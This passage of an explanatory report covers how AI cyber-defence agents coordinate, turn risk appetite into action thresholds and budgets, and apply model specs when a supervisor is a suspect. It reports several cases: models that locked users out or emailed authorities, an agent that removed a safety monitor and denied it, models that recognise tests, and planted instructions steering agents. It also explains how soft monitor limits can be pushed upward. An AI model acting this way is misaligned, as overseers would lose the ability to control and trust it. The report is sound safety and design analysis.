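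A central planner would receive all three proposed actions before any was carried out. It would still need a record showing that payroll depends on those particular accounts and computers, and many companies don't keep such records up to date. Peers can get similar protection from a lock. An agent reserves the payroll service before changing anything the service depends on, and the others have to wait and then check again. The third agent's check would then show that it was about to close the last route. Waiting for the lock adds a short delay, which could matter in a real attack.

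Agents can reduce the other mistake, counting the same evidence twice, by sending the evidence along with their conclusions. The database agent could then recognise its own alert in the identity agent's message. Using different models may also help, but they can still reach the same conclusion. In six of the eight trials by Prinos and Brush, the agents ended up with the same three rules, although the limited catalogue may have left them little choice.

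Investigators could easily miss the cause of the failure. Payroll would have gone out if any one of the three agents had not acted, so all three contributed. But each agent's log, read separately, shows a reversible action and two working routes for payroll.

### Cyber Shield and agents in different organisations

Coordination is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to build a national system of defence agents called Cyber Shield. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described the plan in a lecture in May 2026, and the NCSC published more details on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

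Red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against attacks as they happen. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that they would work across critical infrastructure under the control of the organisations that own them. This resembles the peer design, with some national functions added. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes the six capabilities that the NCSC says it needs:

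| Capability | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Let organisations use AI on live systems with confidence |
| Federated agents | Let agents communicate securely while each organisation controls its own |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Find and deal with weaknesses faster than people can |
| Coordinated detection and response | Share information between organisations to detect and contain attackers |
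| National-level scanning | Check important UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses |
| National-level mitigation | Quickly block known malicious sites and networks across the country |

The NCSC plans to find weaknesses first and then automate the repairs. Detecting and containing attackers would come later, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, so responses to incidents like the stolen finance account are among the later parts of the plan.

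Little of the system exists so far. The Record reports that some form of national scanning already happens but fully autonomous repair does not, and that some of the capabilities depend on significant progress in research. The July plan had no timeline, although Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* had reported that the aim was to have the system operating within five years. The *Cyber Shield* chapter of the NCSC's 2026 annual review still describes a programme to build agents for detection, analysis and response. The case for urgency has grown since July, when the NCSC had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Google's analysts described one four months later.

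The closest working example is a pilot by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The two organisations are also developing Cyber Shield. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations used AI models for a month to search publicly available government code for weaknesses. They found 407, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per weakness.

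In one pilot, a team passed each collection of code through six agents in turn, each checking and challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a weakness after finding a backup protection. A member of the team still checked every line and dealt with the false positives. The pilot is good evidence that a chain of agents can help find weaknesses cheaply, but it provides no evidence about agents containing attacks together, because people decided what to do with the findings.

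In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the results of large-scale scanning. In the pilot, the organisations fixed every critical weakness, but the agents produced findings much faster than people could check them. A national system would increase that backlog unless repairs also became faster.

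Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio doubts that they will, because many important organisations depend on old systems and update them slowly. He also expects cost to be a problem for public bodies. The pilot's model fees were low, but they don't include the cost of paying staff to check the findings or of replacing old systems, which is probably the larger expense.

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, argues that most organisations that suffer breaches have weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, so sophisticated AI attacks aren't their main problem. This is a good reason not to rely on Cyber Shield alone, and the government doesn't appear to be doing so. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* notes that the NCSC also recommends faster updates and less reliance on old systems. The government launched a pledge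 on basic security with 60 founding signatories on the same day as the July plan, though the pledge is voluntary.

Pete Luban of AttackIQ thinks the hardest part will be getting government and companies to share information that others can trust and use. The payroll example suggests that this may be the most serious doubt. Suppose one company's agent mistakes its payroll provider for the destination of stolen data and reports the provider's address. If a national system blocks that address, all the provider's customers will have trouble paying their staff. Other companies' agents may then notice their own transfers to the blocked address and report attacks too. All these reports would result from the first agent's mistake.

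Leaving each organisation in control of its own agents gives some protection, because an owner can refuse to block the address until someone has checked the original evidence. But if many owners wait, the response to a real attack slows down. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's view that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can try a stolen password to see if it works, but before a national block takes effect, the organisations involved need to agree whose evidence is good enough to cut off a supplier they all use, and who can reverse the decision if it is wrong.

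## How can risk appetite be turned into limits on an agent?

Someone has to decide how much disruption a defence agent may cause without permission, and companies already have terms for this kind of decision. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation's leaders are willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the measurable limit that applies this appetite to one system or activity. The NIST report *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from the US government's budget office. COSO, whose risk-management framework many companies follow, uses almost the same wording.

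Quinn and colleagues give invented examples of how an appetite becomes a tolerance. In one, the leaders of a retail company want as little disruption as possible to the websites its customers use. The matching tolerance allows regional managers to accept outages of up to four hours that affect no more than 5% of customers. Anyone can check whether an outage stayed within those limits, but managers could disagree about whether they had kept disruption to a minimum.

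### Why a board's sentence can't steer software

Suppose the board of the finance analyst's company has declared a "low appetite for disruption", and the agent suspects that an attacker is using the analyst's account. Isolating the workstation would disrupt one person's work, but doing nothing might let the attacker encrypt the database and disrupt everyone's. The board's statement gives no amounts, time limits or probabilities for comparing these disruptions.

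If a language model interpreted the sentence, it would be setting the company's risk tolerance, perhaps differently each time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, instead treats the acceptable probability of a harmful change as a number that people calibrate for each deployment.

NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity recommends that organisations include AI-specific risks in their formal risk appetite and tolerance statements, according to Covington's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025). Caponera (2026) writes in *Reframing Cyber Risk, Part 3* that most organisations have an appetite statement, but few have one precise enough to drive automated decisions. This is an impression, not a survey result, and Caponera works for Dataminr, which sells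 security software.

### Ranking services and pricing mistakes

The company can start by ranking its services by how much harm would result if each one stopped. Payments to staff and suppliers might come first, followed by customer orders, email and the finance department's reporting tools. The ranking should also account for the time of day and year, because an hour without the payments database matters much more on the last day of the quarter than on a quiet Sunday.

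Next, the company estimates the cost of disrupting each service and the cost of a breach. *Cost Factors and Metrics*, part of a proposal for cost-sensitive intrusion detection, borrows this approach from credit card and mobile phone fraud detection. It distinguishes between damage cost (the harm from an attack that nobody stops) and response cost (the cost of acting on an alarm).

People will disagree about these prices. In Caponera's example, an agent finds a flaw in a payments system where an outage costs $3 million an hour. The finance director wants to protect revenue, while the head of security wants to close the flaw at once. Both positions are reasonable, and the company has to choose between them before it deploys the agent, because the agent can't reopen the question when it has to act overnight.

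The company then classes each action by its blast radius (how many systems, people and services it can affect if it is wrong) and by how easily someone can reverse it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls the resulting set of permitted actions an "action envelope". An accountable person sets the envelope in advance, and it includes only actions that the company can reverse quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. The agent needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and can't take that action if there is no time to wait for approval.

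Designers disagree about which actions count as reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* classes disconnecting a computer as irreversible and requires a person's approval for it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) treats isolating a computer as reversible because an operator can undo it within minutes. The two views are easier to reconcile if the company considers the action's effects as well as the command. Reconnecting a workstation takes seconds, but if it was isolated from 4:50 to 5:10 pm, a payment that had to be sent from it by the bank's 5:00 deadline will still be late.

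Kang and colleagues set an agent's limits according to the kind of system, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the response. They borrow the idea from driverless cars, which may be allowed to drive themselves only on certain roads in certain weather. In their example, an agent may isolate less important computers by itself, but needs two people's approval to act on services that customers use. It goes back to only giving advice if its information about planned maintenance is missing or out of date.

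### When is acting worth it?

The prices can now produce a threshold for each action. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of acting if it isn't, and *L* the net loss that acting averts if it is. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected saving is larger than the expected cost of a mistake:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Solving for *p* gives the rule:

act if *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

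Doctors have used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *C* gives the rule above.

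*L* has to be a net figure because the response disrupts work even when the attack is real. Suppose shutting down the payments database would prevent £500,000 of damage in a real attack but cost £200,000 in late payments and lost work. *C* is then £200,000 and *L* is £300,000. Using £500,000 for *L* would leave out the disruption and lower the agent's threshold from 40% to 29%.

Here are the results for two responses to the finance incident, using invented prices. The probabilities come from the earlier base-rate example, where one alert gave about 8% and two independent alerts gave about 73%.

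| | Isolate the workstation | Shut down the payments database |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if there is no attack (*C*) | £500 | £200,000 |
| Net loss averted if there is one (*L*) | £50,000 | £300,000 |
| Threshold | About 1% | 40% |
| Average gain from acting at 8% | £3,540 | −£160,000 |
| Average gain from acting at 73% | £36,365 | £165,000 |

After the first alert, the agent should isolate the workstation even though the analyst is probably innocent. Eleven or twelve of these isolations would be mistakes for every one that stopped an attacker, but each mistake would do little harm. The agent should leave the database running until the second alert, when shutting it down becomes the better choice under the rule.

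A rule that leaves out the cost of acting can let an agent do more damage than it prevents. In Caponera's illustrative pseudo-code, the agent acts by itself against an expensive predicted breach only when it is confident enough, but acts against a cheap one "regardless of confidence". Suppose an attacker could do at most £20,000 of damage, and the agent's response is to shut down the payments database, which would cost £200,000. Under this rule, the agent would shut it down even on very weak evidence. Caponera asks elsewhere what an outage costs at a given time of day, but the rule itself would need to include that cost.

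### Checking before acting

The simple rule assumes that the agent must decide immediately, but the agent can often get more evidence first, for instance by having someone phone the analyst. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses a similar choice in medicine and derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should not treat below the lower threshold, should treat immediately above the higher one, and should order a test in between.

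Suppose a two-minute phone call would settle the matter, but a real attacker would do an extra £20,000 of damage in that time. Acting at once avoids that damage but risks a mistake the call would have prevented, so it is better only if *p* is above *C* ÷ (*C* + £20,000). For the database shutdown, that threshold is 200,000 ÷ 220,000, or about 91%, so someone should phone first even if *p* is 73%. For isolating the workstation, the threshold is about 2%, so the agent should isolate it and then have someone phone.

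These results depend on the analyst being reachable. If the analyst is on a flight, for example, the agent must go back to using the 40% threshold or have someone else it can ask.

### Capping the total

The company can also limit how much disruption the agent may risk without approval. Suppose it sets an allowance of £100,000 in any 24 hours and deducts the full *C* of each unapproved action, however likely the attack is. Isolating the workstation uses £500 of the allowance. Shutting down the database would use £200,000, which exceeds the allowance, so a person has to decide, even if an attack is 73% likely.

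The cap is useful even though the shutdown is worth £165,000 on average under the threshold rule, because that rule relies on *p* and the agent may get *p* wrong. It may have counted the same evidence twice, or an attacker might have planted the alerts. If the two alerts partly share a cause, as in the earlier example, the probability is about 21% and the shutdown is a bad decision. The cap doesn't depend on *p*, so it still works when the agent is overconfident.

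Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, tested a shared cap in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, while the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in total. A price alert made buying look sensible to all the agents at once. With only individual limits, every order passed its check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate, and reached 48 times with 1,000 agents. When the agents shared a single budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit.

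The agents were buying supplies, not fighting attackers, but a false alert could easily affect defence agents in the same way as the price alert. Mohammadi also analysed recorded runs of AI agents in which someone had planted a malicious instruction. On average, each instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same outside action, even though their tasks differed. A company with 50 defence agents therefore shouldn't assume their mistakes will be independent.

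The budget let through only 14% of the orders that followed the price alert. Ordinary orders before the alert all went through, but later ones had to wait until the allowance was renewed. A defence agent could likewise use up its allowance on false alarms in the morning and have none left for a real attack in the afternoon.

### Enforcing the limits outside the model

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when conditions change or an attacker manipulates the agent. Limits that exist only in the model's prompt can fail in the same situations as the model. A separate program should therefore check each action before it takes effect.

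In *RATION* (2026), a monitor that follows fixed rules intercepts every tool call and checks both the call itself and running totals, such as how many records the agent has already changed. It blocks any call that would break an explicit limit and reports the relevant rule to the agent. For softer limits based on expected behaviour, the monitor pauses the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit to 1.5 times its previous value to avoid repeated interruptions. A soft limit of 100 would rise to 150, then 225, and would pass 500 after the fourth interruption. Soft limits are useful for catching an agent that has drifted off course, but they can't cap its actions because a persistent agent can keep raising them.

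In Mohammadi's budget, a trusted program decides how much to deduct for each action. The agent can't reduce the deduction by calling a permanent transfer refundable, and an action that the program doesn't recognise gets the highest deduction that could apply. The program reserves the amount before the action starts, so two agents can't spend the same allowance. If a person approves an action that exceeds the budget, the program records it as a separate exception and leaves the limit unchanged. If approval raised the limit instead, approving one database shutdown might also let the agent isolate another 400 workstations.

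For the most disruptive actions, Kang and colleagues require approval from two people. They want the approval screen to show which systems the action would affect, how uncertain the agent is, and whether a way to reverse the action is ready.

The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* has to write a reversal script for every action it proposes, so that rollback is quick. The system also tries containment actions on a copy of the network first, to avoid mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates website names into network addresses. The published tests measured how accurately the system detected attacks and how fast it responded, but not whether the reversal scripts worked.

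Kang and colleagues make the agent's authority depend on rehearsals. If the rollback for an action fails in rehearsal, or takes longer than the company allows, the agent loses permission to use that action until the rollback passes again. Repeated rehearsal is a good test of whether an action is reversible, because a script that worked in March may fail in June after an engineer changes the network.

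Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, argue in *Self-Healing by design* (2026) that a system's autonomy should be proportional to its owner's risk appetite, and that the owner should be able to adjust the limits. In the demonstration they built, an operator steers a vehicle using one of two displays. The software regularly restarts each display from a clean copy, which removes any malware hiding in its memory. Restarting the display in use could be dangerous, so the system first shows a countdown and switches to the other display. The operator can bring the restart forward or postpone it, but cannot postpone it indefinitely.

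One proposal is to start the system with low autonomy, in which it only keeps logs, and to increase its autonomy as it proves reliable. At the highest of the three proposed levels, the system can change its own response rules. A company that allowed this would need to store the spending cap and the list of forbidden actions somewhere the system can't edit.

### PocketAgents and its eighteen trials

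In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built and tested an enforcement layer of this kind. Each agent consists of three files. The prompt explains how to investigate, and the context file describes the network, including which computers and services to trust. The manifest lists what can trigger the agent, how much data it may read, which actions it may request and what its report must contain.

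The language model only searches a limited set of records and writes a report in a fixed format that states whether it has confirmed an attack and what to block. A deterministic program then checks that the report has every required field and that the action is on the manifest's list. If both checks pass, another component carries out the action. This gives the same protection against instructions hidden in logs as the closed menu of responses described earlier.

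The researchers tested two agents on a small emulated company network. One looked for connections to a server an attacker used to control infected computers, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. Both could request only one action, blocking a network connection. The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

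Each agent ran three times with each of three language models:

| Model | Attack contained | Report rejected | No attack confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful trials, the attacker infected one computer and stole no files. The block came between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven computers and stole four files.

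One successful trial shows why a language model can be useful here. The infected server had two connections to the same outside address. One carried ordinary monitoring data, and the other linked a malicious program to the attacker. The agent blocked only the second. A rule based on the address alone would have either cut off the monitoring or left the attacker connected.

The four rejected reports all came from the agent that looked for stolen data. In three of them, GPT-4o-mini described its findings in ordinary prose and never produced a report in the required format. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight correctly formatted reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues defend this strictness because the model's conclusion may have changed since an earlier report, and acting on the old one would be risky. That is a reasonable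 concern, but the strict rule did not prevent the attacker from getting the files.

The researchers could see why each trial failed. A missing report calls for a better prompt or model, whereas a wrong finding of no attack calls for better evidence. The trials don't show whether the checks improved PocketAgents' decisions, because the researchers didn't compare it with a version that acted on the model's free text. They also don't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic, because every trial included an attack. The researchers planned 36 runs, but the model providers rejected half of the requests before any investigation began.

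PocketAgents has several gaps in how it could enforce risk appetite. The program doesn't check that the blocked address appeared in the records the model read, although the researchers confirmed afterwards that it always had. The manifest can't require a second approval or make a block expire after an hour. The report also states only whether the agent has confirmed an attack, not how likely the attack is, so the program has no probability to compare with *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). A company could add prices and a running total to the manifest fairly easily, but a trustworthy probability would be much harder to get because it would have to come from tests that include plenty of harmless activity.

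### Uncertain prices

All of these calculations depend on values that nobody knows exactly. If the true *C* and *L* for the database shutdown could each be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the threshold could be as low as 14% or as high as 73%. An 8% probability is too low to justify a shutdown anywhere in that range. A 73% probability justifies one across most of that range, but with almost no margin at the highest threshold, which is another reason to involve a person in that decision.

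The decision to isolate a workstation is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. If *C* were twice its estimate and *L* half its estimate, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 4%, and the agent should still act at 8%.

Prices that are too low are harder to notice than prices that are too high. In Mohammadi's simulation, charging half the correct price let the agents exceed the company's limit in 32% of runs, with no warning. Charging four times the correct price blocked nearly all the work, which somebody would soon notice and fix. The prices that count towards a cap should therefore err on the high side. In the threshold rule, though, an inflated *C* makes the agent too slow to act, so the company may want to use a cautious price for the cap and its best estimate for the threshold.

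The rule also assumes that *L* stays the same as *p* changes, which may not hold in the finance incident. Signs of copied passwords make an attack more likely, but they also mean that the attacker could reach more systems, so stopping the attack is worth more. The company would have to update both *L* and *p* when the second alert arrives.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its results often seemed implausibly far from the probabilities at which they treat patients in practice. The doctors may have been wrong, or the model may have left out something they cared about. A security team may also distrust the model when its agent isolates a dozen innocent people for every attacker, even if the arithmetic is correct.

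### Rare large losses and small ones that add up

An average cost can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose that a mistaken database shutdown usually costs £100,000, but one time in a hundred it corrupts the payment records and costs £10 million. The average is about £200,000, the same as before, so the threshold doesn't change. But a board that would risk £200,000 might refuse any chance of losing £10 million.

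Caponera, like Kang and colleagues, cites the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024 as a real example of a rare, very large loss. The update disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines lost an estimated $500 million. No AI agent decided to release the update, but an agent with access to as many machines could make a similar mistake.

Mohammadi handles uncertain losses by pricing each action at its value at risk, the amount its actual loss should exceed only 5% of the time. This would make matters worse for the database. Because the £10 million loss happens only 1% of the time, the shutdown's price would be £100,000, half its average cost, and would just fit within the company's cap. Expected shortfall, which averages the worst 5% of outcomes, would give a price of about £2.1 million, and Mohammadi notes that the budget could use that measure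 instead. For actions whose losses could close the company, a flat ban is simpler and doesn't depend on estimating a 1% chance correctly.

Small actions can cause the opposite problem. A cap of £100,000 allows 200 isolations at £500 each. That figure assumes that the analyst can borrow another computer, but if the agent isolates all 60 computers in the finance department, there are none to borrow. The program would record £30,000 of disruption, well within the cap, even though the department had stopped working. The payroll failure had the same cause, since each action was harmless only if the others didn't happen.

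The same weakness appeared in Mohammadi's simulation. When the event that triggered the orders also made losses harder to recover, the agents exceeded the company's limit in 59% of runs, even though the program recorded them as being within it. Raising the prices once the event began helped only if the program detected the event almost immediately. Fixed limits for each service are cruder but don't need such quick detection. For example, the company could forbid the agent to isolate more than five finance computers at once, or to close the last remaining way to send payroll.

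An attacker might also set off false alarms on 200 computers so that the agent reaches its cap before the real attack. Giving each service its own cap would limit the damage, because false alarms in the warehouse wouldn't count towards the finance department's cap.

### The cost of waiting

Limits on an agent's actions reduce the harm from overreaction but can increase the harm from doing too little. Finner and colleagues warn against both. In four of the five failed PocketAgents trials, the attack succeeded after the enforcement program refused a report. A company that counts only the disruption its agent causes would record no harm in any of these trials.

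The company can estimate what its cap costs. If the agent needs approval to shut down the database at 73%, and nobody responds until the attack is over, the company loses an average of £165,000 more than if the agent had acted. Kang and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a qualified person can intervene in time, using records of how quickly staff answered past requests. If that probability is 90% during the day, the average loss per request is £16,500. If it is 30% at night, the loss is £115,500. The company could then decide whether to pay for a night shift or raise the cap after hours.

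Instead of raising the cap, the company could let the agent take a smaller step while it waits, such as isolating the workstation or limiting how many records the account can copy. Kang and colleagues also allow conditional permissions. For example, an agent could temporarily gain permission to isolate an important server it normally can't touch if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the security system itself sound. The company would have to define these conditions carefully, since an attacker who knew them could try to fake them.

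Sometimes waiting is the right response to a real attack. Finner and colleagues compare this to an antelope whose body puts off fighting an infection until it has escaped a lion. A warship might keep using a radar that an attacker has probably compromised, because losing the radar in battle would be worse. The finance department might let the payroll run finish before disconnecting the server, if the attacker seems to be after something else.

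### Harm to people outside the company

Risk appetite is the risk an organisation's leaders accept to pursue its own aims, so limits based on it may leave out harm to everyone else. For example, if a company shuts down its payments database, some employees may miss their rent, and a small supplier may be unable to pay its own staff.

Suppose the shutdown would also cost suppliers £400,000, whether or not the attack was real. *C* then rises from £200,000 to £600,000 and *L* falls from £300,000 to −£100,000, so the shutdown would do more harm than good even if the attack were certain. But if the shutdown would also stop the attacker from stealing the suppliers' bank details, a theft that would cost them £500,000, *L* becomes £400,000 and the threshold is 60%. Counting outsiders can make an action harder or easier to justify, and the company can't tell which from its own figures.

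Laws and contracts are a partial answer, because they cover only the harms that somebody has written into them. Quinn and colleagues note that legal and regulatory requirements can affect an organisation's risk tolerance. If a contract makes the company compensate suppliers for late payments, the cost becomes part of its own *C*. A regulator could forbid an agent to interrupt certain services, such as emergency calls, whatever the company's risk appetite.

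Some harms are also hard to price. Mohammadi suggests keeping separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, so that saving money can't make up for exposing personal data. A hospital could allow its agent to cause a limited amount of financial disruption but no interruption to patient care. Patients would still depend on the hospital's leaders to set the limit on interrupting care, because the threshold rule doesn't require one.

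## What should the model itself do when its instructions run out?

A spending cap can stop a defence agent from shutting down the payments database without approval, but still permits many smaller actions. The language model inside the agent chooses among them, and its choice depends largely on how its developer trained it. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish documents describing the conduct they are training for. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) calls these documents "model specs" and notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

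In a variant of the finance incident, the account requesting access to the database server belongs to the manager who supervises the agent. This manager approves the agent's riskier actions, reads its reports and can switch it off. The alert about copied passwords concerns the manager's computer. A planned security test might explain everything, but a thief may have the manager's password, or the manager may be stealing payroll data. The plan requires the agent to ask the manager before restricting a senior employee's account. Nobody who wrote the plan considered that the manager might be the suspect.

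### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made the change because models now take more consequential actions, so they need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". They should still respect what people want from them and accept human oversight.

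OpenAI's Spec still ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's rules for particular products come next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds an application, then the user's. Defaults rank lowest, and the model can drop them when the context makes it obvious that it should. Under an older edition, the *Model Spec* (2025), text that the model reads in files, web pages or tool output has no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it.

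For a defence agent, the company would normally be the developer and the manager a user, so the company's instructions outrank the manager's. If the company had told the agent that nobody may exempt their own account from an investigation, the manager could not cancel that instruction. In the variant, the company has given no such instruction.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, describes a new root rule on human oversight. The model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it. It may not hide relevant information from them or evade their monitoring, directly or indirectly. OpenAI tells the model that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident and doesn't take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for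 it. If the model disagrees with such a decision, or notices signs of dangerous or hidden behaviour, it should raise the concern through a legitimate channel where one exists.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on two ways a model can go wrong. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out what the person may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. Under that rule, an agent that may not lock the manager out shouldn't ask the identity agent to do so.

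The older edition had detailed rules for autonomous agents. The agent and its user first agree on a scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects they will accept and when the agent must ask. The agent then keeps to that scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. It should prefer steps it can reverse itself over steps the user would have to reverse. OpenAI also banned the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

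OpenAI has since loosened one of these rules, at least formally. Controlling side effects was a root rule in August 2026 and is now a user-level one, so a user can explicitly waive it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. An instruction like "deal with the finance alerts" would hardly count as permission to lock out the manager. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on the view that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

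### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap. Anthropic uses much of the constitution to explain its reasons, hoping that a model that has learned them can apply them to cases nobody listed.

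The two companies nevertheless give similar advice on drastic action. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic advises Claude to choose the most cautious option available if departing from its instructions seems justified. Raising a concern or declining to continue is better than acting alone. It is also better to do this before starting a task, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one that was finished or never started. Anthropic compares this to a surgeon, who should voice doubts before an operation rather than walk out in the middle of it.

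Anthropic's reasons are practical. Claude often can't verify who it is dealing with or see the wider situation. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies of the same model run at once, so they may all make the same mistake in judgement. Anthropic accepts that, in principle, Claude could be right to report serious misconduct to outsiders without permission once it has exhausted other options. But Anthropic asks Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports from an AI.

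These reasons are especially strong for a defence agent because it sees the company mainly through logs, attackers try to fool it, and the company may run dozens of copies of it.

### Models that acted on suspicion

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that in some tests the model responded to apparent wrongdoing by locking users out of systems it could reach, or by emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it found signs that a company planned to falsify a drug trial and wrote to regulators.

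The behaviour appeared when the wrongdoing was serious, the model had tools such as a command line, and its instructions urged it to take initiative or act boldly. Anthropic found that earlier models had done the same thing less readily. It advised customers to be careful with instructions to act boldly where the model might see something ethically dubious.

Opus 4 is long out of date, and its successors may behave quite differently. The conditions still matter because nearly all of them are present in a defence agent's ordinary work. The agent has powerful tools, its owner bought it to act without waiting, and its input consists largely of signs that somebody may be doing something wrong. It encounters apparent crimes all day, most of them false positives, while a customer-service chatbot might rarely encounter one.

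More recently, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI's system card reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than at work, so the real improvement could be smaller than the measured one.

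OpenAI tries to deal with this in the Spec by saying that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good argument for the rule, since it came out of a security test but reached a real company's network. Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action should count too.

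Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This is the nearest recent case to an agent acting against its own supervisor. A monitor does part of the manager's job in the finance variant.

### Four responses to the manager's account

The agent could do nothing, report the alerts to someone other than the manager, take a small reversible step, or lock the manager out. Suppose the agent reports the alerts and, as the small step, simultaneously puts a hold on the new database access. The hold expires automatically after 30 minutes.

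| Response | If the manager is innocent | If a thief has the account | If the manager is stealing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No harm | The thief reaches the database | The manager reaches the database |
| Report to someone else | An awkward phone call | Works if somebody answers in time | Works if the report bypasses the manager |
| Hold the access and report | The manager waits up to half an hour | The database is safe for now, but the thief keeps the manager's other access | The same, and the manager learns that the agent has noticed |
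| Lock the manager out | The manager can't work or supervise the agent | The thief loses the account | The manager loses the account |

In security, doing nothing is often less cautious than it looks, because an attacker can gain access while the agent waits. It is also hard to reconcile with either company's guidance on raising concerns. An older edition of OpenAI's Model Spec nevertheless made it the default when root rules conflict.

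Both companies endorse reporting, but the agent needs somebody to report to. In an example from OpenAI's older edition, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company's internal wiki. The model finds that they now include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The right response is to ask the user whether these are the intended instructions. In the finance variant, the user is the suspect, and a thief would answer yes, so the company has to give the agent the name of a second person in advance, such as the head of security.

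The threshold rule from the previous section helps compare the hold with the lockout. The probabilities come from the earlier example, in which two alerts gave 21% if they partly shared a cause and 73% if they were independent. The other figures are invented, and those for the hold assume that the second person usually answers within half an hour.

| | Hold the access | Lock the manager out |
|---|---|---|
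| Cost if the manager is innocent | £200 | £5,000 |
| Net loss averted if the account is in the wrong hands | £45,000 | £50,000 |
| Average gain at 21% | £9,292 | £6,550 |
| Average gain at 73% | £32,796 | £35,150 |

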